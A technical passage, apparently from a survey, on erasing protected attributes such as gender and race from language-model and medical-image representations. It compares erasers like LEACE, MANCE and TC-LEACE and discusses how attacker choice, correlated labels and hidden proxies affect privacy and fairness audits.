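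The data used to fit the eraser also matter. In one experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African-American English among the happy tweets and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix. The table shows sentiment accuracy (%) before erasure and at two levels of the attackers' accuracy at predicting race.

| Share among happy tweets | No erasure | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
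| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

With balanced data, removing race had almost no effect on sentiment accuracy. With an 80% share, it lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, to not far above chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute this drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of HSIC. But the correlation would reduce accuracy even with a perfect estimate. If the groups are equally large and the test tweets are just as skewed, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits predictions fully independent of race to 70% accuracy. A custodian whose sample exaggerates the link between race and sentiment will therefore destroy information that the eraser could have kept with a representative sample.

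### Keeping edits close to real vectors

Task labels measure only one kind of damage, and a custodian rarely knows everything else that recipients will need. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that real representations lie near a manifold, a thin, curved region of the space. An edit that moves a vector off the manifold may damage unlabelled information, so the eraser moves vectors only along it.

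MANCE trains a neural-network probe for the attribute and computes, for each vector, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It then finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the original representations and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the main directions in which those neighbours vary. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. The procedure runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

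The tests covered 119 settings, of which 39 paired 13 language models with three attributes: gender, sycophancy and response safety. The other 80 used the 40 CelebA attributes, each with two sets of control attributes that the edit was supposed to preserve. Avitan and colleagues limited how far accuracy on the control task could fall and compared erasers within that limit. The table gives average leakage in the text settings, in points above the majority guess, and the number of settings in which each eraser stayed within the limit.

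| Eraser | Control loss up to 1 point | Control loss up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38 of 39) | 13.7 (39 of 39) |
| Iskander and colleagues' method | 9.5 (37 of 39) | 9.4 (38 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39 of 39) | 4.0 (39 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (38 of 39) |

The paper's counts for Obliviator are inconsistent. In these figures, it is within the limit in all 39 settings, but another comparison has only 13 at either limit, with no leakage in any of them. Sycophancy makes up a third of the text settings, and linear erasers could already remove it easily. The gender results are more informative. With at most 5 points of profession accuracy lost, MANCE++ brought the attacker to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, and Obliviator did so for none.

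On CelebA, erasure was hardest when the controls were the attributes most correlated with the target, such as lipstick when the target was "male". MANCE++ stayed within a 3-point limit for 34 of the 40 attributes, and Obliviator did so for 15. The manifold restriction seems to account for much of the gain, since a version without it left 6 to 10 points of leakage in the text settings.

The leakage figures are optimistic. The only attacker was a small neural network with 128 hidden units, similar to the probe that MANCE trains against. For erasers that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues reported the round in which test accuracy was closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, sampling error is about one percentage point, so picking the best of up to 60 rounds can make a small leak look like none. Obliviator's results were selected the same way, so the comparison with MANCE is more reliable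 than the absolute figures. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed probe, not guarantees.

### Rebuilding the original from the cleaned vector

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. Simai and colleagues object to the second use. In the example with groups at +a and −a, shrinking a lowers HSIC without losing any information, so a high HSIC with the original vector is not the same as keeping most of its content. Their autoencoder keeps the HSIC penalty for the attribute but measures preservation by reconstruction. For an encoder e and a decoder d, it minimises the average of

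‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(X), Z)

Their theorem concerns the ideal case. If X′ = e(X) is independent of Z, then

I(X; X′) = H(X | Z) − H(X | X′, Z)

Perfect reconstruction means that X′ and Z together determine X, so the last term is zero. X′ then retains H(X | Z) of the information in X, the most that any function of X independent of Z can retain. The theorem therefore guarantees that the eraser removed no more information than necessary, but it assumes that X′ is independent of Z.

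In their simulation, Simai and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the content worth keeping, U, is independent of the attribute. They drew three independent normal coordinates for U and made a four-valued attribute depend on one of them, with strength α between 0 and 1. A fixed random network turned U and the attribute into 16-dimensional vectors.

A neural-network attacker's accuracy stayed near chance (25%) at every value of α. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from the cleaned vectors. The related coordinate became gradually harder to recover as α rose, though most of it survived up to α = 0.5. The eraser removed the conflicting content and kept the rest, as desired, but real representations may not confine the conflict to a single coordinate.

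On Bias in Bios, the autoencoder, which did not use profession labels, kept considerably more profession accuracy than Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without those labels. All figures are approximate percentages.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
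| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

Chance accuracy for gender is 53.7%, so the Llama vectors still leaked gender noticeably at the point of comparison. Profession accuracy on unedited DeepSeek vectors was 84.8%, so even Obliviator's best result in this comparison shows a larger loss than the mild one Akbari and colleagues described.

Simai and colleagues used a network with five hidden layers as their main attacker, then tried other kinds. On the mention-detection tweets, where chance was 50.1%, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, with 57.3%. The nearest-neighbour classifier was the simplest of the three, yet it exceeded chance by more than twice as much as the four-layer network.

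A direct test of independence also detected remaining dependence on race. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the race labels 500 times. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size at a 5% significance level, so chance alone would produce about one rejection in 20.

| Tweets per sample | Mention detection | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
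| 1,000 | 0 of 20 rejected | 0 of 20 rejected |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 rejected | 4 of 20 rejected |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 rejected | 10 of 20 rejected |

The test rejected independence every time on unedited BERT vectors. Erasure lowered HSIC at least 67-fold on both datasets, but someone who tested only 1,000 tweets would have wrongly concluded that it had removed all information about race.

### Who chooses the attackers

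The authors of each eraser mostly chose the attackers for their own tests, and the choices differ a great deal.

| Eraser | Main attackers | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | scikit-learn neural networks | Average of five runs |
| Obliviator | Three neural networks and seven SVMs | Highest accuracy of the ten |
| MANCE | One small neural network | Round closest to chance on test data |
| Autoencoder | Neural network with five hidden layers | Highest of three restarts, for the best of five trained erasers |

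Simai and colleagues chose the best of five trained erasers for each method, which makes their comparison fair. Training the autoencoder only once will probably give a somewhat worse result than the one they report.

Kernel erasers, FaRM and KRaM were all presented as protection against nonlinear classifiers, but later attackers recovered the attribute from each. This is a reason to discount any new claim of complete erasure until other researchers have attacked the method. Obliviator has resisted attack better so far. Avitan and colleagues and Simai and colleagues show that it reduces accuracy more than their own methods do, but neither paper reports an attacker that recovers the attribute once Obliviator has run to completion.

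Linear probes can match neural networks on unedited vectors and still be inadequate for auditing an eraser, because erasure removes exactly the signal that they detect. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained both kinds of probe for many identity groups on embeddings from a wide range of models. Overall, the linear probes did as well or very slightly better, though exceptions included dialect in tweets, the attribute in DIAL.

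An attacker who knows the eraser may be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B for toxic and non-toxic prompts. They used a published method that applies an invertible affine map to give both groups the same average and covariance. New probes predicted toxicity from the edited vectors with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers reversed the map, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited vectors. This attack does not work on projections such as LEOPARD's, which have no inverse because they discard dimensions.

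The gains are still substantial. On biographies, a small network could recover gender well above chance after linear erasure, while the best recent erasers hold much stronger attackers to within a few points of chance. Task accuracy after erasure has also improved. With gender accuracy at about 56%, profession accuracy on BERT vectors was 51% with KRaM in Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests and 74% with the autoencoder. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) provides independent support for part of KRaM's original claim. It tested several erasers against a neural network attacker and found that KRaM leaked less than others on several datasets, though often with lower task accuracy for the worst-served group.

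In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg's attackers predicted race in the mention-detection tweets with 63.1% accuracy after adversarial training. The best attack on the autoencoder reached 57.3%, on vectors from a different language model. That is about half as far above chance, which is progress for a custodian who wants to make inference harder, but it does not justify telling the people in the data that their race can no longer be inferred.

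## Experiments on correlated attributes in text and medical images

Elazar and Goldberg balanced most of their data so that the task label was not correlated with race, gender or age. Custodians rarely have such balanced data, because real task labels are often correlated with the attribute they want to remove. Other researchers have therefore increased this correlation gradually or chosen data in which it is already strong.

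### Why a probe borrows from the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a gender probe may use a correlated attribute such as profession even when the gender features alone give perfect accuracy.

They illustrate this with vectors of two coordinates, one for profession and one for gender. The first coordinate is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women.

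| Person | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The theorem concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on data that a line can separate.) A probe that used only the gender coordinate would classify all six people correctly. The nearest of them, a male surgeon and a female nurse at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), would be at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the probe gives profession the same weight as gender, their distance grows to 1.41, and nobody else is closer. The max-margin probe therefore uses both coordinates equally, although this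 doesn't improve its accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues show that the same tilt occurs whenever the task features also separate the attribute's two values among the examples nearest to the clean boundary. The correlation only has to hold among these examples, so the tilt can occur even if the dataset as a whole has equal numbers of male and female surgeons.

INLP deletes the direction that the probe found, which gives the last column of the table. Before this projection, a profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate classified everyone correctly, regardless of gender. After the projection, it labels two of the men as nurses and two of the women as surgeons, and the other two people fall exactly on its boundary. The classifier now sorts people by gender, although its weights have not changed. The remaining line still predicts gender, so a second round of INLP would delete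 that too, leaving every vector at (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues prove general results about both kinds of damage. The first projection either mixes the task features with the attribute's features or damages the task features alone, and later projections cannot repair this. After enough rounds, INLP can delete all the information in the vectors.

Adversarial training has a related weakness. Suppose an encoder must compress the two coordinates into one number, which can represent either profession alone or a mixture of profession and gender. In an illustrative example from Kumar and colleagues, both options allow perfect predictions of profession and leave the adversary with 50% accuracy on gender, but the mixture gives the profession classifier a larger margin. Training therefore favours the encoder that uses gender, and the adversary's accuracy does not reveal this.

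The proofs assume fixed vectors in which the task and the attribute occupy separate coordinates. This favors erasure, since real networks mix the two, which would make them harder to separate. Kumar and colleagues dropped the assumption in their experiments.

### Raising the correlation in text data

They used four datasets, the last two of which come from the same sources as Elazar and Goldberg's tweets.

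| Dataset | Task | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Does the sentence contain number words? | Extra length, from ten added copies of the word "pad" |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence |
| PAN16 tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Dialect tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred from location and wording |

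The experiments used several versions of each dataset, each with a different predictive correlation κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. The labels are uncorrelated when κ is 0.5, and each determines the other when κ is 1. For example, if 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons, κ is 0.8.

It is generally hard to check whether an eraser has removed the right features. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with classifiers that did not use the attribute. For the PAN16 tweets, for example, they trained the classifier only on tweets by women, so that gender could not help it. They then froze the encoder and the classifier and ran INLP on the vectors. A good eraser should not have changed the classifier's accuracy.

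INLP instead ruined most of the classifiers. On the synthetic sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when κ was higher. Accuracy dropped to chance on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on both collections of tweets at every κ except 0.5, even at 0.6, a modest correlation.

Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy starts to fall may leave users with a classifier that is less fair than the original. Researchers can test this directly on the synthetic data by adding or removing the padding and measuring how the prediction changes. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing the padding shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length.

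Keeping the classifier frozen is a harsh test, because a real user would probably retrain it after erasure. The appendix to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* reports that retraining after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three datasets tested when κ exceeded 0.8. On the synthetic data, again at κ = 0.8, stopping at the first drop in accuracy left a classifier whose predictions changed by about 10 points depending on the padding.

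The appendix also includes a test of probes on vectors that don't encode the attribute. At κ = 0.5, a probe on the clean classifier's vectors scored about 50%, as it should. Its accuracy rose with κ because the task features in the vectors became informative about the attribute. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a false alarm, since they count a feature as belonging to the attribute only if changing the attribute would change the feature. That definition suits someone who wants to know what a model has learned, but it is less reassuring for privacy, because an attacker can exploit a correlated feature just as well as a causal one.

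For adversarial training they needed a measure that works without editing the input. Their spuriousness score looks only at examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation word, and compares a classifier's accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If the clean classifier classifies 80% of these examples correctly and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score agreed well with the padding test, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise.

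On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score at every κ but left it well above zero. The adversary's accuracy settled near κ instead of 50%, which doesn't show whether the negation features were completely removed. Complete removal would leave the adversary at κ, because the task features still predict negation that well, but a representation that retains some negation features could give the same accuracy. On the two collections of tweets, adversarial training did not significantly improve on ordinary training. Kumar and colleagues tried adversary weights from 0.00001 to 2, and none brought the score to zero.

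Adversarial training that started from a clean classifier made the classifier use the attribute, both on MultiNLI and on the synthetic sentences. On the synthetic data, ordinary and adversarial training both gave a score of zero when the labels were perfectly accurate. When 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped, adversarial training raised the score but ordinary training did not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the effect.

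Balancing the data used to fit the eraser prevented the collapse on the three real datasets. But a custodian can balance the data only for tasks it knows about, and under the theorem, the probe can tilt even when the data is balanced. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any eraser by applying it to a classifier known to be clean and checking whether the classifier stays clean. They expect other erasers that rely on probes to fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but a correlated task causes problems for it too.

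### Treatment history in chest X-rays

He and colleagues measured this problem on the X-ray collection from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax as the task label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute. The images divide as follows.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

Pneumothorax appears in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88.1%) and in 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (10.9%). The difference is 0.771, so the imputation ceiling, the best AUROC for predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone, is 0.5 + 0.771/2 = 0.886.

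The main vectors came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. He and colleagues tried to recover the attribute from them with logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, and used whichever did better on validation data. One version of the attacker received only the vectors. Another also received the diagnosis, and its score counts only comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs on new patients. TC-LEACE is the eraser that removes covariance with the attribute separately within each task label.

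| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE vectors still leak information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis gives, though they would pass two common audits. When two patients have the same diagnosis and only one has a tube, the attacker ranks the pair correctly 77% of the time (95% interval 74% to 80%). The first audit trains and scores a linear probe on the fitting data, where the LEACE formula guarantees an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The second tests the best attack on all patients. Its AUROC is 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so the vectors seem to reveal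 less about the tube than the diagnosis does.

Sampling error accounts for some of the leak. In a later exploratory analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors that the custodian would release, so the linear guarantee held exactly for those vectors. The logistic attacker's AUROC fell from 0.608 to 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and from 0.604 to 0.530 among those with one. The remaining leak comes from the within-label covariance, which LEACE doesn't target. TC-LEACE, fitted the same way, reduced the two AUROCs to 0.502 and 0.483.

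### Who bears the cost

When an honest recipient trains a classifier for pneumothorax, LEACE lowers its AUROC by 0.176 if the classifier is linear, but by only 0.021 if it is a neural network. LEACE therefore hides the link between diagnosis and treatment from linear models but does not remove it.

About 73% of the linear loss comes from pairs of images that differ in tube status. Before erasure, the linear classifier ranked a treated pneumothorax above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube 94.9% of the time, and an untreated pneumothorax above such an image 88.6% of the time. It probably used the tube as a shortcut, which earlier work had documented in pneumothorax classifiers. After LEACE, these rates fell to 61.4% and 80.8%. Doctors most need to find untreated cases, so losing the shortcut might be welcome, but LEACE made those cases harder to detect too.

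A custodian could have predicted most of this from the unedited vectors, using the formula that He and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores. The formula predicts a loss of 0.146 from the pairs that differ in tube status, and the actual loss was 0.128.

TC-LEACE cut the total linear loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It restored the linear classifier's AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces to 0.854, so its advantage doesn't come only from letting the classifier use the shortcut again. The custodian needs both labels for every case in the fitting data. TC-LEACE then produces a single affine map that deletes at most two directions, and the custodian can apply this map to new vectors without knowing either label.

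TC-LEACE did not improve privacy over LEACE in the main experiment. Within diagnosis groups, the neural-network attacker did equally well after either eraser, and the logistic attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE. This improvement occurred only among patients without a pneumothorax. For them, the fitting data contained about 100 images with a tube from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted both erasers on the release itself, the neural network reached 0.655 within diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. This suggests that TC-LEACE would protect better with more data, although 0.655 is still a clear leak.

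The overall audit is a misleading way to compare the two erasers. It gives TC-LEACE 0.857 and LEACE 0.804, so an auditor who relied on it would choose LEACE. The difference reflects the attribute's association with the diagnosis, which TC-LEACE is designed to keep. Within diagnosis groups, the two erasers leak about equally, and LEACE makes the linear classifier much worse.

### An eraser that adds what it should remove

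Other researchers had proposed post-hoc orthogonalisation specifically for chest X-ray vectors. The method predicts each coordinate from the protected attribute by linear regression and subtracts the predicted part. For a two-valued attribute, this amounts to shifting every vector in one group by the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose one coordinate records only the diagnosis, with 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. In the counts above, its average is 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, so the method subtracts 0.77 from it for every patient with a tube. Among patients with a pneumothorax, its value is now 0.23 with a tube and 1 without. Among the others, it is −0.77 with a tube and 0 without. The coordinate originally gave no information about treatment beyond the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can now tell from it exactly who has a tube.

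He and colleagues saw the same effect in real vectors. The table gives the neural-network attacker's AUROC within diagnosis groups. DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model, and BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and their captions.

| Image model | Unedited | LEACE | Orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

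The cause is the same as with QLEACE: the method uses the attribute's true value to choose each edit.

The X-ray results come from one hospital and one pair of labels. Each test fold had only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, so the estimates for that group are uncertain. He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses before the main run, but one of them came from their earlier exploration of the same images. They also tested only linear erasers, so the experiment doesn't show how much Obliviator or the autoencoder would leak within diagnosis groups.

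### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA to test whether the pattern depends on the strength of the correlation. They explored the data for 20% of the people in it, wrote down their hypotheses, and then looked at the data for the remaining 8,142 people, which included 161,840 photographs. They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. The difference in the share of positive task labels between the groups with and without the attribute to hide ranged from almost zero to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones. The vectors came from four general-purpose image models.

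After LEACE, linear attackers scored close to chance on new people, at 0.538 to 0.554, but neural networks given only the vectors averaged between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the image model. Among faces with the same task label, the neural networks averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, and kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. In this dataset, using a linear probe would mislead an auditor far more than ignoring the task label.

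The overall score exceeded the score within task labels by only 0.003 on average. The gap grew with the strength of the association, reaching 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs, compared with 0.033 in the X-rays. Removing the smiling and cheekbones pair cut the slope of this trend roughly in half, but it remained positive. For weakly associated attributes, an overall audit with a strong attacker gives nearly the right answer.

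The results did not support one of He and colleagues' hypotheses, that TC-LEACE would reduce the average loss over all pairs for linear users comparing faces that differ in the hidden attribute. The loss fell with all four image models, by 0.0065 to 0.0071, but after correction for twelve tests the p-values ranged from 0.056 to 0.109. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs, but made it very slightly larger in the most weakly associated third, probably because it may delete two directions where LEACE deletes one.

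The test also had a technical flaw, because the analysis accepted a bootstrap resample only if every combination of the two labels still had enough photographs, and only 356 of 1,000 resamples passed. The failure still makes sense. If the task label is almost unrelated to the attribute, LEACE removes little task information that linear users could use, so TC-LEACE has little to restore. A custodian can easily compute this association from the labels before choosing an eraser.

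### Race in medical images

He and colleagues knew which task label carried information about the attribute, but often nobody knows where the information comes from. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme example in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan, but standard neural networks predicted self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

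The researchers then tested proxies that might explain this. They tried to predict race from some of the proxies alone. They removed others from the images, or held them constant, and checked whether prediction got worse.

| Suspected proxy | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Both, without the image | 0.61 |
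| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone, two collections | 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.95 and 0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | All of them, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |

No single part of the image accounted for the race predictions either. A model given only one ninth of an X-ray usually did almost as well as one given the whole image. Covering the regions that had most influenced the prediction lowered the AUROC, but it remained at 0.67 or more. The AUROC was still above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and it was above chance even at 4 by 4. After a filter had removed the coarse structure, the models still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Blurring lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.64 and 0.72, and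 adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80.

One result fits the pattern less well, because a model that Gichoya and colleagues trained on X-rays with the same distribution of diseases in every racial group had an AUROC of only 0.75. Equalising the groups normally means discarding images, so a smaller training set could explain part of the drop, but disease may also matter more than the diagnostic labels suggest. The researchers acknowledge that clipping bright areas to test the role of bone density may leave some bone visible.

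They conclude that removing race from medical images may be impossible, and that developers should instead measure how well a model works for each racial group. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the detection "is not due to proxies", but their evidence shows only that the recorded proxies they tested cannot account for most of the models' accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

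### Later explanations and a dispute

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, challenged the broader claim with ultrasound videos of the heart. Their networks predicted sex well, but race less well. A model trained at Stanford predicted race with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 on Stanford patients and 0.63 to 0.71 on patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Models trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60 on Cedars-Sinai patients. A list of patients' other illnesses, without any video, distinguished White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.62.

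They then varied how strongly race correlated with sex or age in the training data. In one training set, for instance, 80% of the White patients and 20% of the others were men. As these correlations changed, the AUROC for race moved from 0.53 to 0.85. When all the White patients were men and all the others women, the model predicted race about as well as it could predict sex. Changing the racial balance, however, barely affected predictions of sex or age.

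This shows that a network can score well on race by recognising something else. It doesn't settle whether the same happened with the X-rays, and Duffy and colleagues say that they cannot generalise to other kinds of image. By the formula for the imputation ceiling, a single two-valued proxy would have to be 94 percentage points more common in one racial group than in another to produce an AUROC of 0.97. Age, sex and disease differed far less than that between racial groups in the X-ray collections. If proxies explain the result, there must be many of them, or strong ones that nobody had recorded.

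One possible explanation is how hospitals take the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect predictions of race, and that correcting for them reduced the tendency of models to miss disease in underserved groups. This could explain why information about race seemed to be present throughout the image, since a setting can alter the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues had checked that models could still predict race within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment, but staff can use different settings on the same machine.

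Other work also suggests that acquisition accounts for part of the effect, though it doesn't show that acquisition accounts for all of it. *RadDiff* (2026) used a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and found that the differences between racial groups were mainly in procedure and context rather than anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a model identified race from counts of pixel intensities, which contain no shapes.

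Unexpected proxies also occur outside imaging. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, features that few data custodians would have listed for removal.

A custodian who works from such a list can't tell when it is complete. In the X-ray study, age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUROC of at most 0.65, while models with access to the image stayed above 0.95. Training an attacker on the released vectors requires no list, because the attacker can use any proxy it finds. But the attacker's overall score is a poor summary of what it learned. The score rose to 0.85 in the heart videos largely because race had become a stand-in for sex or age. It fell below the ceiling in the Dunedin X-rays even though the vectors still showed which patients with the same diagnosis had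 a chest tube.

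## Tests of whether removal changes a model's decisions

An attacker's score measures what can be recovered from the vectors, not whether a model that uses them treats men and women differently. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier researchers on linear erasure assumed a classifier trained on cleaned vectors would ignore the removed attribute. Experiments that test the classifier's decisions give mixed results.

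### Two claims that can come apart

Suppose a hospital wants to hire surgeons from the collection of biographies in which 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons and everyone else is a nurse. If each person's vector is (W, Z), where W is profession and Z is gender, the hospital selects everyone with W = 1, the value for surgeons. If the vector is instead the exclusive-or of W and Z, which is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses, the hospital selects everyone with a 1.

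| Vector | Best accuracy for gender (equal groups) | Men selected | Women selected | Male surgeons selected | Female surgeons selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (W, Z) | 100% | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Anyone can read a person's gender from the vector (W, Z), but changing only the gender coordinate would not change any decision. With the exclusive-or, changing a surgeon's gender would reverse the decision, even though no classifier can predict gender better than chance.

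With the exclusive-or, selection rates are equal overall but not within professions, so a test of decisions has to specify which people it compares. Most experiments on biographies compare women and men in the same profession. In hiring experiments, researchers usually submit the same résumé under two names.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates for each occupation, which is the share of women in the occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies minus the same share for men. With names and pronouns left in, their simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the occupation contains. Removing first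 names and swapping the pronouns changed 4.6% to 12.2% of all predictions, depending on the representation.

They then deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". To measure how much gender information remained, they trained new classifiers on 42,000 of these scrubbed biographies, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. A classifier based on the presence or absence of words still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. Because each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, occupation could not help predict gender, so the remaining clues lay in how men and women in the same occupation describe themselves.

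Scrubbing reduced the gaps in true positive rates and barely affected overall accuracy, but some occupations kept large gaps. Women still tended to do worse in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the simplest representation, from 0.86 to 0.71 for averaged word vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. These correlations don't measure the size of the gaps, so they understate the improvement.

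The neural network gives each word a weight when it combines a biography into one vector. When names and pronouns were removed, it gave more weight to "women" in every occupation, and the pattern was similar for "husband" and "mother". It also gave "women" some weight in occupations with little or no gap, which suggests that a model can use gender without producing a gap, though a large weight is weaker evidence of use than a changed prediction would be. The network trained on scrubbed text also gave extra weight to "she" when the word appeared in test biographies, so scrubbing only the training data is risky. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the extra weight to the word vectors, which let a network respond to words it never saw in training.

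### Erasing gender from the vectors instead

*LEACE* measures the same kind of gap before and after linearly erasing gender from BERT vectors of biographies. The root-mean-square gap over occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158, leaving only about a third of the original reduction. Gender helps predict profession, so training favors classifiers that use any remaining trace of it. The gap compares true positive rates for men and women within a profession, where LEACE can leave differences. A classifier with 28 possible outputs can also recover some information that linear guarding hides.

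Earlier nonlinear erasers have a similar weakness. Akbari and colleagues applied several of them to representations of biographies, plotted the results, and found that men and women were still distinguishable within each profession. When vectors are shared, the gap measured after refitting the classifier is more relevant, because recipients train their own classifiers.

### Bias inside the model and bias in its output

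Measuring bias in the vectors is cheaper than building and testing a complete application, so many researchers have used it as a substitute. The usual measure for word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, it computes

s(w) = average similarity of w to list A − average similarity of w to list B

where A might contain career words and B family words. The test adds up s(w) for a list of male words, subtracts the total for a list of female words, and divides by the standard deviation. A large positive result means that the male words lie closer to the career words than the female words do.

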